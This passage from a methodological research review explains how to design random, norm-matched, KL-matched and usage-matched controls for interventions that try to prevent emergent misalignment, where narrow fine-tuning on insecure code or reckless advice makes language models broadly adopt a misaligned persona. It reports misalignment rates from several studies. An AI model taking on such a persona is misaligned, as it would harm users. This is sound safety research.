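Another possible control is an untreated run on less data, stopped when it reaches the same narrow performance as the treated model. One such run may not be enough, because misalignment doesn't always increase with learning. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-64 LoRA, misaligned answers fell from 5.1% at the lowest learning rate to 1.3% at the middle one and 0.6% at the highest, while training loss also fell and insecure code became more common. In that setting, an intervention that slowed learning might raise the misalignment rate. Testing the untreated model at several points during training and plotting broad misalignment against narrow performance would be safer. A treated model that falls well below this curve is less misaligned than reduced training alone would make it.

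### Changed output

An intervention can also change the score by changing how many of the model's answers are coherent prose. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 runs, raising the learning rate from the middle value to the highest lowered misalignment from 10.4% to 3.75% of all answers, but raised it from 15.8% to 19.6% within coherent prose. These figures imply that coherent prose made up about 66% of answers at the middle rate and only 19% at the highest. When a model answers a question about its wishes with Python code, the judge has little to mark as misaligned, so a shift towards code makes the model look safer.

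Sometimes the low rate of misaligned answers is real. Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned code model answered in code 702 times out of 800 and gave 87 coherent prose answers. They found a single misaligned answer, which may have been one of those 87. To test whether answering in code masked more misalignment, they fine-tuned a related coding model and prompted it to reason in words before answering. The share of its answers in prose rose from 26% to 88%, but only 2 of 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

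The format of the training data can have a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) converted advice data into a coding format without changing the content, and misalignment fell significantly. An intervention that happens to push a model towards code could plausibly reduce misalignment in the same way.

An intervention can also lower the measured rate of misalignment by making more answers incoherent. In the insecure-code runs of Kaczér and colleagues, persona steering at strength 1 cut misalignment from 4.0% to 0.7%, a reduction of 82%, but incoherent answers rose from 19% to 55%. If all four figures are shares of all answers, misalignment among coherent answers fell from about 5.0% to 1.6%, or by 68%. Steering therefore still appears to help, but by less than 82%. At strength 5, only 3.4% of answers were incoherent and 0.1% were misaligned, so steering can reduce misalignment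 without making more answers incoherent.

Filtering out answers before scoring doesn't solve the problem, because the arms are then compared only on the answers that remain. Some filters are strict. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) discards answers that consist mostly of code, then those with a coherence score of 50 or less. In one variant it raises that threshold to 99, keeping only the most coherent answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* chooses learning rates aiming to exclude roughly 20% of answers at the end of training.

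A random arm exposes this problem only if it changes the output as much as the real intervention does. Researchers should therefore report how many answers in each arm were prose, code or refusals, as well as the share that were coherent. They can also test whether a difference between two arms depends on one particular cut-off by varying the thresholds, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does when it repeats its ranking of models under 15 combinations of alignment and coherence thresholds.

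### A training signal without information

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that a language model could get better at mathematics when its answers were rewarded at random. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions, receives a score for each, normally based on whether the final answer is correct, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The surviving share, meaning the part of the gain that random rewards did not reproduce, is (29.1 − 21.4)/29.1, or about 0.26, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent benefit did not depend on the rewards being correct.

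Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment. On AIME 2025, a newer competition, the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared even for Qwen.

Shao and colleagues attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with probability 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 but can fall only to 0.72. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and they favour whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which Shao and colleagues thought was helping it solve the problems.

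Another explanation is contamination: the test problems were in the model's original training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Rewarding incorrect answers also improved Qwen's score on MATH-500, but on an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers it had already seen.

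Format probably also matters. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the untrained base model's score, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt format. When training starts from such a low score, a model that has only learned to present its answers properly can appear to have improved at mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on another test, LiveMathBench, with improvement on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. It suggests that the model may have become better at following the expected format.

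Researchers have not settled on one explanation for why random rewards can help. *Checking the Checkers* cites work arguing that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes a broader explanation, that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour the prompt already brings out. To test the role of the prompt, the paper reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings followed an instruction to solve a maths problem.

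The same control would work for a reward based on interpretability, such as one that rewards a model for keeping an SAE latent inactive. Researchers could shuffle the rewards among the answers, which preserves the rewards' average and spread but removes their link to the latent. They would need to run this control on the same model and test as the real intervention, since random rewards produced most of the gain in Qwen but did little for Llama.

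## How to build a random control that matches the real intervention

Shuffling rewards removes little besides the factor being tested, but replacing a concept direction with a random one changes several things at once. The random direction lacks the concept's meaning, usually accounts for less of the model's activity, and may affect the model less. Unless researchers match the last two properties, they can't tell which difference made the real intervention work.

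### Drawing a random direction or subspace

The simplest control is an isotropic random vector, which is equally likely to point in any direction. To draw one, researchers take d independent numbers from a normal distribution, where d is the number of entries in the residual stream, and divide the vector by its length. Its cosine with any fixed direction (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 5,120, that is 0.014. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared 320 such vectors with a real steering vector in Qwen3-14B and measured a standard deviation of 0.0141 for the cosines.

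In a high-dimensional space, an isotropic random vector is almost perpendicular to the concept. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) uses both ordinary random directions and ones restricted to be exactly perpendicular to the real subspace. The restriction changes an isotropic vector very little.

To build a random subspace of rank k, researchers draw k random vectors and make them perpendicular to one another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* built its rank-4 control this way and projected it out at the same three layers as the persona subspace, in the same training loop. The control matches the persona intervention in rank, layers and operation, but not in how much each projection removes.

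### How much a random subspace removes

Let u be an isotropic unit vector and h an activation. The d squared entries of u add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each averages 1/d. If we rotate the coordinates until h lies along the first axis, the overlap between u and h depends only on u's first entry. The squared length of h along u therefore averages ‖h‖²/d. Each of the k perpendicular directions in a random subspace V contributes this amount, so

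average of ‖Vᵀh‖² = (k/d) ‖h‖²

Projecting out a random rank-4 subspace in 5,120 dimensions removes about 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length. If a concept subspace of the same rank contains 5% of the squared length, projecting it out removes 64 times as much squared length, or eight times as much length. This larger change could disturb the model more than the random control does, even if the subspace had nothing to do with the concept.

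Drawing the random subspace again doesn't help, because its share of the activity will still be close to k/d. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calculates how much single draws vary around k/d. The spread is largest when the activity lies in few directions, and it shrinks as k grows. The paper's formula is for a matrix of gradients, but the same algebra applies to activations. Even if all the activity lay along a single direction, a rank-4 draw would carry 0.08% of it on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 percentage points.

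The 5% is hypothetical, but real concept directions can carry similar shares of the variance. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction fitted to labelled texts carried between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five different representations. Random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, and none of the 500 draws carried as much as the fitted direction in any representation.

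*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* doesn't report what share of squared activation length lies in its persona subspace, but one of its checks gives a rough minimum. Along at least one persona direction, the median activation had a component at least 5% as long as a typical activation. That is at least 0.25% of the squared length, about 13 times a random direction's share. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and states that no usage-matched control was run. Its random projection did not prevent misalignment, but one that removed as much of the activation as the real projection might have.

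### When random deletions do nothing, and when they do a lot

Projecting out a random direction can have very little effect. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how far apart a model's average activations were for sentences that express a concept and matched sentences that don't. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, projecting out the concept direction reduced this separation by 66.3% on average, while projecting out a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio between the two reductions was 2,552.

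Henry warns against reading that ratio as an effect size. The models' width, d, ranges from 512 to 5,120 dimensions, so 1/d is between 0.020% and 0.195%, and the average random effect also falls between those values. The ratio is therefore roughly the concept's effect multiplied by d, and doubling a model's width doubles it. Henry also excluded 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce the separation at all. In every remaining combination, removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions, which is more informative than the ratio.

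Random deletions become harmful when they remove a large part of a layer. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from the activations. Jiang projected out the direction a probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed or the budget ran out. Jiang then compared the subspace formed by these directions with a random subspace of the same rank, measuring the relative drop, which is the fraction of the model's above-chance accuracy lost after deletion.

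In Pythia-160M, a small language model, removing 256 random directions out of 768 caused a relative drop of 0.418 on Dyck, a task that asks how deeply nested the current bracket is. The same number of random directions cost only 0.024 on Parity, which asks whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. Jiang also trained small transformers with 128 dimensions from scratch on each task:

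| Task | Directions removed, of 128 | Drop, probe subspace | Drop, random subspace | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.95 |
| Dyck | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 | 0.37 |
| Parity | 32 | 0.516 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Parity | 96 (average) | 0.945 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

On Dyck, the surviving share falls from 0.95 to 0.37 only because both subspaces got bigger. The k/d formula helps to explain this, because it applies to the concept directions as well as to the activations. A random subspace of rank 100 in 128 dimensions contains, on average, 78% (100/128) of the squared length of any concept direction. Removing that subspace therefore removes most of the concept too, so it no longer works as a placebo.

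The formula doesn't explain why a model can still do Parity after losing three-quarters of a layer. Parity has two possible answers while Dyck has 11, and Jiang intervened at the last layer for Parity but the first for Dyck. Either difference may matter. Researchers can't predict how harmful a random control will be from its rank alone, so they have to measure it on the model and task they are studying.

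### Matching usage

The simplest way to make a random projection remove as much as the real one is to raise its rank. In 5,120 dimensions, a random subspace needs 256 directions to remove 5%. But projecting it out also blocks the training signal along 256 directions instead of the real projection's four, so this control matches the amount removed but not the rank.

Matching both requires directions that the model uses more than average. The following procedure constructs them:

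1. **Measure the activity.** Run the original model on the training data and compute M, the average of hhᵀ at the layer in question. The share of squared length that a unit vector u carries is uᵀMu divided by the sum of M's diagonal entries. Compute this share, s, for each concept direction.
2. **Set the concept aside.** Replace M with (I − VVᵀ)M(I − VVᵀ), where V is the concept subspace. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix outside V. They are perpendicular to V and to each other, and each has its own share of the activity.
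3. **Split the eigenvectors.** Put the ones with the largest shares, perhaps 50 of them, into a busy group and the rest into a quiet group.
4. **Draw and mix.** Draw a random unit vector b from the span of the busy group and a random unit vector a from the span of the quiet group. If they carry shares s_b and s_a, the control direction is

   u = √(1 − w) a + √w b, with w = (s − s_a) / (s_b − s_a)

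5. **Repeat.** Do the same for each remaining concept direction, drawing every new a and b perpendicular to the earlier ones.

The mixture carries exactly the share s because the two groups come from different eigenvectors, so their contributions add up. For example, if a concept direction carries 1.25%, b carries 4% and a carries 0.01%, then w is 0.31. If s doesn't lie between s_a and s_b, the researchers need to draw again.

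Two directions with the same average activity can still differ, since one may be moderately active at every token and the other extremely active at a few. Researchers should therefore compare the whole distribution on text they didn't use to construct the control. They should also log how much each arm removes throughout training, because the match may drift as the weights change. A highly active direction may also be essential for something basic, such as grammar. If deleting it garbles the model's output and misalignment falls, the control has reproduced the benefit only by damaging the output. If deleting it does more general damage than the concept projection but misalignment stays high, the case for the concept is stronger.

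Jiang used a simpler match for single directions, choosing random ones whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting these random directions caused a relative drop of at most 0.004 across 32 combinations of model, task and other settings. The amount of variance removed therefore does not explain the damage in cases where deleting the probe direction did harm.

A probe's direction can also carry too little variance for deleting it to be a useful test. In one pretrained model, the probe's direction for Parity carried no more variance than a random direction, so the tiny effect of deleting it was weak evidence about whether the model needed it. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the probe direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

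Another option is to keep an isotropic random direction but subtract more along it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) rescaled the subtracted vector at each token to match the length of the component that the real projection removed. The real direction changed the study's outcome by 15.22 percentage points, while 20 random directions changed it by an average of −1.88 points, with a standard deviation of 3.56.

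Matching the length of the change rules out length as an explanation, but the control is no longer a projection. If the real direction carries 5% of the activation's squared length in 5,120 dimensions, the control subtracts about 16 times as much as the activation typically has along the random direction. This overshoots zero and in effect steers the model by a different amount at each token. Unlike a projection, the control also wouldn't block the gradient along that direction during training.

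For interventions that don't change activations, researchers have to match a different quantity. With gradient projection, they need to match the share of the gradient that the subspace removes. With a penalty like Ustaomeroglu and Qu's, they need to match how far the latents would have moved in the penalised direction without the penalty. Twenty random latents that training barely changes would incur almost no penalty, so the control arm would be nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

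### Matching the size of a steering vector

In steering, researchers choose the size of the vector they add, so the control's length is easy to match. They draw a random direction from an isotropic distribution and scale it to the real vector's length, as Drake and Eberstadt did. The control should stay fixed throughout training, as the real vector does.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used the same five norm-matched random vectors across prompts and answer encodings (how the options map onto what the model has to write). The real vector's average standardised advantage over the random ones was 4.94 with the original encoding and zero with the reversed encoding. Results for individual random vectors differed from these averages by less than 0.2. Adding more random vectors would not have revealed that the real vector's effect depended on the encoding.

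Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* added vectors half as long as a typical activation at three layers of an otherwise unmodified model. 4.7% of the answers remained coherent with the persona vector, compared with 86.9% with a random vector of the same length.

Luo and colleagues therefore match the disturbance instead of the length. They measure it by KL divergence, which says how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. For small changes, the divergence is approximately

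½ c² vᵀFv

where v is the direction, c the strength, and F a matrix (the Fisher information) that describes how sharply the predictions respond to a small step in each direction. For each vector, Luo and colleagues searched for the strength at which the average divergence on neutral prompts lay between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change. A vector to which the model is insensitive gets a larger c, so it can't lose merely because the model hardly notices it.

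This match depends on the choice of neutral prompts, and in a training experiment it would be exact only at the start. Still, it removes an important advantage of the real vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared real vectors with norm-matched, KL-matched and label-shuffled ones on already trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the real vectors did substantially better than all three.

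SAE latents require a finer match because most of them are inactive at most tokens. If a latent fires at three tokens out of 100, steering in proportion to its activity changes only those three, whereas a constant random vector changes all 100. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, matched the size token by token:

real intervention: h′ = h + αzw

control: h′ = h + α‖zw‖r

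Here z is the latent's activity at the token, w is its direction, α is the strength, and r is a random unit vector. When z is zero, neither formula changes the activation. The control uses the same r at every token of a text because the real intervention's changes all lie along one line. If each token had its own random direction, the control's changes would tend to cancel out in any later layer that combines several tokens.

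### Matching the directions a model normally uses

Activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions, so an isotropic vector usually points in a direction in which they vary little. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a more realistic baseline. They recorded activations, generated artificial ones from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance (how much the activations vary in each direction), and used the difference between two of the artificial activations as the control vector.

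Covariance-matched random vectors favour the directions in which activity varies most. Each carries about 1/PR of the variance, where PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions over which the activity is spread. If PR is 50, a covariance-matched vector carries about 2% of the variance, roughly a hundred times as much as an isotropic vector in 5,120 dimensions. The concept direction may carry more or less than this, so covariance matching doesn't replace the usage match.

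In GPT-2, covariance-matched vectors changed the predictions more than isotropic vectors of the same length. This difference largely explained why SAE errors had seemed unusually disruptive. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic direction, and the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee had called the SAE's errors "pathological". The errors' effect was generally close to that of covariance-matched vectors, though it varied by layer.

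Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier baseline, which moved each activation toward a randomly generated one. This subtracts the original activation, so part of the baseline's large effect comes from erasing what was there. Using the difference between two unrelated activations avoids the problem, and the results were similar whether those two were real or artificial.

Artificial activations with realistic statistics don't reproduce every property of real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built activations from SAE latents and found that they lacked the plateaus around real activations, where small changes barely affect the output.

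A dictionary-aligned control takes its direction from the SAE. Lee and colleagues replaced r in the formula above with the direction of another randomly chosen latent. In one of their tests on suppressing personal data, the latent being tested beat the isotropic control but lost to 14 of 20 other latents. Beating an isotropic control shows only that a latent does more than noise, which is weak evidence for choosing that latent if most latents do too.

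Researchers who select latents in several stages can make the control stricter still by drawing it from latents that passed the earlier stages. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds rejected candidates in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream has about the same norm as the chosen set's. In BLOCK-EM, a control of 20 latents drawn from the 480 rejected by the steering tests would show whether those tests improved the selection, provided that the penalty was about equally active for both sets.

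### Scrambling the labels

The controls so far change the direction but don't test the procedure that found it. That procedure might produce a useful direction from any set of texts, even if the labels are meaningless.

To test this, researchers can shuffle the signs. A steering vector is often the average of many differences, each between the activations for a positive and a negative example. Flipping the sign of each difference at random before averaging keeps the texts, the layer and the method, and should cancel the concept. Luo and colleagues built 320 vectors this way from 128 pairs about sycophancy. They compared these with isotropic vectors and with random combinations of the eight directions along which activations varied most. All the vectors had the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. The real vector's average effect was 4.23:

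| Random vectors | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws beating the real vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Within the top eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector passed the test for a higher average effect against the first two groups but narrowly failed it against the shuffled vectors. The last column suggests that it failed because some shuffled vectors were similar to it, rather than because the labels hardly matter. A quarter of the shuffled vectors still pointed largely the same way as the real one, and the four that beat it had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93.

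The overlap arises because random signs cancel only imperfectly. What remains is a short vector, and scaling it up to the required strength also scales up whatever is left of the concept. Luo and colleagues show that the cosine has a standard deviation of about

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u the real direction, and rms the root mean square over all pairs. A is large when the individual differences already lie mostly along the real direction. Here it was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. More pairs wouldn't help, because the leftover concept and everything else shrink at the same rate.

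Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside the comparison. Researchers could also make the shuffled vectors perpendicular to the real one. This hardly matters for isotropic vectors, but here it would remove much of the concept from them.

When a classifier or regression supplies the direction, researchers can permute the labels and refit it. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* did this and found that removing the refitted direction left the probe's performance largely unchanged. *Prior Directions* (2026) scrambled how examples were paired and refitted a whole subspace. Scrambling the pairs works only for methods that use the pairing. A difference of averages is the same however the examples are paired, so its scrambled control would be identical to the real vector.

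For a direction extracted from a fine-tuned model, the natural control is to fine-tune on harmless data and repeat the extraction. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did this with secure code. The resulting direction separated activations at chance level (50.0%), compared with 99.6% for the direction from insecure code, so the extraction procedure doesn't find a strong direction in every fine-tuned model.

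### Other concepts and scrambled text

A direction can have a larger effect than every random vector and still be less specific than its name suggests. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for separate directions for abstaining from questions that are ambiguous, beyond the model's knowledge, or harmful. Random vectors did not change whether Qwen3-4B abstained, but steering along the direction for one kind of question also changed how often the model abstained on the others. If the researchers had studied only ambiguity and used only random controls, they could have mistaken a general tendency to abstain for a response to ambiguous questions.

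Researchers should therefore include the direction for a neighbouring concept, extracted in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides two candidates, rank-4 subspaces for writing style and topic, extracted with the same method and number of prompt pairs as the persona subspace. None of the paper's training runs projects them out. Such a run would show whether removing any meaningful contrast of this kind prevents misalignment. The style subspace would need care, because the paper's rank-8 persona and style subspaces overlap by 18%.

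Methods that change the prompt need a text placebo. For inoculation, the same paper scrambled the added note while keeping its length, and measured how strongly the first training step pushed the model toward misaligned answers. The intact note weakened this push, and the scrambled one had only about a tenth of the effect. The paper did not compare the two notes over a full training run. Scrambling destroys grammar as well as meaning, so a fluent but irrelevant note of the same length would show whether any readable introduction weakens the push.

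### Choosing among the controls

A projection needs at least a control that matches its rank and usage, and a steering vector needs one that matches the disturbance it causes. The remaining choices depend on the claim. Random vectors may be enough to show that the direction matters, but researchers also need controls that use scrambled labels and neighbouring concepts if they claim it matters because it represents a particular concept.

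| Control | Alternative explanation it can rule out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic unit vector | Any projection at this layer would help | Amount of activity removed |
| Norm-matched vector | Adding any vector of this length would help | How strongly the model reacts |
| Vector matched token by token | The benefit comes from the size and timing of the changes | Whether the model normally uses the direction |
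| KL-matched vector | The real vector merely disturbs predictions more | Length, and effects outside the neutral prompts |
| Rank-matched subspace | Losing this many dimensions would help | Amount of activity removed |
| Usage-matched subspace | Removing this much activity would help | Importance for basic abilities |
| Covariance-matched vector | Any direction typical of the activations would help | The exact share of activity |
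| Dictionary-aligned vector | Any latent from this SAE would help | How researchers selected the latent |
| Latents from the same candidate pool | The last selection stage adds nothing | Whether the earlier stages add anything |
| Shuffled signs | The same texts and method would work without correct labels | Leftover overlap with the real vector |
| Direction refitted on permuted labels | The fitting procedure finds a useful direction in any data | Amount of activity removed |
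| Direction for another concept | Any meaningful direction would help | Components that the concepts share |
| Scrambled text of equal length | Any added text would help | Fluency |

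## Removing a direction during fine-tuning, compared with removing a random one

In two published experiments, researchers projected persona directions out of a model's activations throughout fine-tuning, then repeated the training with random directions instead. Both times, removing random directions left almost all of the misalignment in place, so the choice of direction clearly mattered. However, both experiments used isotropic random directions, which matched the persona directions in number but not in how much the model uses them.

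### One direction in a 32-billion-parameter model

Drake and Eberstadt call their version persona-orthogonal fine-tuning. They ran the insecure-code experiment described earlier with a rank-32 LoRA and three training seeds per arm, and sampled 800 answers from each model. The table shows the share of all answers that were misaligned, with the share of coherent prose answers in brackets.

| Seed | No deletion | Random direction deleted | Persona direction deleted | Surviving share |
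|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% (6.13%) | 4.38% (5.07%) | 1.62% (1.96%) | 0.88 (0.75) |
| 1 | 5.12% (6.83%) | 4.50% (5.49%) | 0.75% (0.82%) | 0.86 (0.78) |
| 2 | 5.50% (7.39%) | 6.00% (9.96%) | 1.12% (1.44%) | 1.11 (1.43) |

Across the three seeds, 123 of 2,400 answers were misaligned without any deletion, 119 with a random direction deleted, and 28 with the persona direction deleted. The pooled surviving share, the fraction of the reduction that remains after subtracting the effect of the random deletion, is 0.96. This share varies between seeds partly because the misalignment rate with a random direction deleted was sometimes slightly below the rate without deletion and sometimes slightly above it. Deleting the persona direction gave the lowest rate in every seed.

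The random deletion also had some effect. With seed 2, its 48 misaligned answers made up 9.96% of coherent prose, which implies about 480 coherent prose answers, compared with about 600 in the untreated run. Most of the rise from 7.39% to 9.96% therefore comes from the drop in coherent prose answers, and the share of 1.43 overstates the advantage of deleting the persona direction.

The rates of insecure code given earlier, 8.0% after persona deletion and 10.4% after random deletion, show that deleting the persona direction reduced the narrow skill of writing insecure code only slightly more than deleting a random one. They don't show how much either deletion reduced the skill relative to the untreated model. In Drake and Eberstadt's code-security test, 27.8% of the untreated model's coherent code was insecure. If the 8.0% and 10.4% rates come from the same test, both deletions removed well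 over half of the skill. Deleting a single random direction is unlikely to do that much damage, so the tests may differ. A direct comparison with the untreated model would show how much each deletion reduced the skill.

Their explanation is that the persona is a shortcut. A LoRA has limited capacity, and adopting a bad character improves its predictions of insecure code while using little of that capacity. Deleting the persona direction blocks the shortcut, so the LoRA has to learn a dedicated solution for the code instead. This would fit their results for the fully fine-tuned model, which had enough capacity to learn such a solution and rarely gave misaligned answers. After full fine-tuning, moving the activations along the persona direction barely changed the loss (a slope of −0.004, compared with −0.52 before any fine-tuning).

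But the control has a weakness, because the slope along a random direction was about zero before fine-tuning, so deleting that direction removes nothing that training would have used. Deleting the persona direction does remove something useful, and deleting another equally useful direction might have the same effect, whatever that direction represents. This is plausible because the persona direction also helped the model predict secure code. A stricter control would delete a direction that has a similar slope on insecure code but doesn't separate misaligned answers from aligned ones.

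The persona direction has another advantage over a random one, because Drake and Eberstadt computed it from answers to the same eight questions they later used to score the models. It may capture something about how misaligned answers to those questions look. To check this, they could compute a direction from the same answers with shuffled labels, or score the models trained under deletion on other questions. They did test on twenty other questions when they added the direction to a finished model, and it still caused misalignment.

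### Four directions in a 14-billion-parameter model

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the independent researcher Mohammed Nadaf removed a rank-4 subspace, rather than a single direction, while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The subspace came from the original model, so it can't have been fitted to the misaligned answers that this training produced. Each of the three main arms has three training seeds and 2,100 answers, and the arm in the last row has 700 answers.

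| Projected out during training | Misaligned answers | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Random subspace | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Persona subspace without its overlap with the assistant direction | 0.0% | 0.002 |

The surviving share is 27.5/27.7, or 0.99. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so garbled text can't explain the fall to zero. The misalignment rate was zero at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. After a second pass through the data it was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for a model trained equally long without the projection, so the projection did not merely delay misalignment.

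The random arm also resembled the untreated arm question by question. For example, on the question that produced the most misalignment, both models gave misaligned answers 48% of the time. If the random projection had worked like a weaker version of the real one, it should have lowered some of these rates.

The last column of the table, narrow adherence, is more troubling. It is the share of answers on the training topic that show the behaviour the model was trained to produce, here reckless financial advice. Nadaf had decided beforehand that the projection should lower it by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell by 90.2. So the projection may have stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all.

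Narrow adherence can't show whether the model learned from the data, because it uses the same judge and the same alignment score as broad misalignment, with a threshold of 50 instead of 30. A model that gives well-aligned answers to everything will score zero on both, even if it has learned a lot from the data. For the same reason, the perfect adherence score of 1.000 for a model trained on harmless data under the same projection is uninformative. The loss on held-out examples of the bad advice would be a better measure of learning because it doesn't depend on the judge.

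Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice may be part of the disposition the subspace carries, so no intervention could remove one and keep the other. Alternatively, the projection may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Asking the trained model to write dialogue for a villain would help distinguish these explanations, but Nadaf didn't run this test on this model.

A surviving share of 0.99 doesn't make this result stronger than Drake and Eberstadt's, because the narrow behaviour disappeared too. Their deletion left some misalignment, but their two deletion arms learned the narrow skill to a similar degree, so the remaining difference is easier to interpret.

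Nadaf also tested whether the projection worked by altering the model's default character as a helpful assistant. The persona subspace overlaps with an "assistant direction" that other researchers have linked to that character, with an average cosine of 0.565 between the two. Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the training. The misalignment rate was again 0.0%, so the effect doesn't depend on the overlap.

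Nadaf also acknowledges that the random control's three seeds share a single random subspace, so they capture variation between training runs but not between subspaces. The mismatch in usage is probably a more serious limitation.

Drake and Eberstadt warn that removing the persona direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. They base this on their medical experiments, where steering away from the direction raised misalignment. Nadaf's financial data were also openly harmful, but projection eliminated misalignment. Projection also eliminated it with advice on extreme sports, where the untreated rate was 25.9%. The two studies used different models and training methods, but the warning may apply to subtracting a fixed vector rather than to projection.

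### Blocking weight changes instead of activations

Misalignment was 26.6% with Nadaf's gradient projection and 26.7% without it, in two runs per arm. Narrow adherence was 0.819 with the projection and 0.801 without it.

Another arm did the opposite and let the trained matrices change only along the persona subspace. Misalignment fell to 11.5% and narrow adherence to 0.507, whereas misalignment should have persisted if the subspace were its main route. This is probably because the model could change in only about a dozen directions and so learned less. Restricting the changes to a random subspace of the same size would test this explanation, but Nadaf didn't run that control.

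The experiment that blocked eight directions shared by the weight changes of misaligned models measured a margin rather than a misalignment rate. The margin for each of 195 questions is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, so a lower value is better.

| Blocked during training | Average margin | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −34.61 | – |
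| Random subspace of rank 8 | −34.76 | −0.149 |
| Shared weight subspace of rank 8 | −35.15 | −0.541 |

Subtracting the random arm's effect from the shared subspace's leaves (0.541 − 0.149)/0.541, or 72%, so more than a quarter of the effect came from blocking any eight directions. The remaining effect is small and uncertain. Each arm had only one seed, and just over half of the questions moved in the intended direction. A one-sided test on the shared subspace's effect gave p = 0.033 with the questions treated as independent and 0.052 with related ones grouped. The judge classed 22.6% of answers as misaligned without the block and 20.9% with it, a difference of about 12 answers in 700. Nadaf didn't have the random arm's answers judged.

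Without any block, 17.1% of the squared size of the relevant LoRA weights lay in the shared subspace, whereas a random subspace of rank 8 would contain about 0.16% on average. Blocking the shared subspace therefore restricted roughly a hundred times as much of the update as blocking a random one, but its effect on the margin was only 3.6 times as large. A random control that blocked as much of the update might have had an equal or larger effect.

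Blocking the shared subspace also made the model worse at writing villains on request. A similar margin for tasks such as villain dialogue and explanations of malware fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while it was 9.56 with the random block. This drop is more than ten times as large as the improvement in broad misalignment. Both margins rise when the model assigns harmful text a higher probability, so the block may have suppressed such text wherever it appeared. Nadaf planned a weaker version of the block that could have helped separate the two effects, but didn't run it.

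The source of the subspace may explain why one gradient projection had no effect and the other had some. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also removes a direction from the weight gradient, but derives it from the LoRA weight update. The aim is to prevent the model from learning a spurious link while keeping the concept available for legitimate uses. Nadaf's results are consistent with the idea that gradient projection works only if it removes directions along which training changes the weights. They don't establish this, because one experiment used judged answers and the other used margins, and Nadaf never measured how much the two subspaces overlap.

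### Results without a random arm

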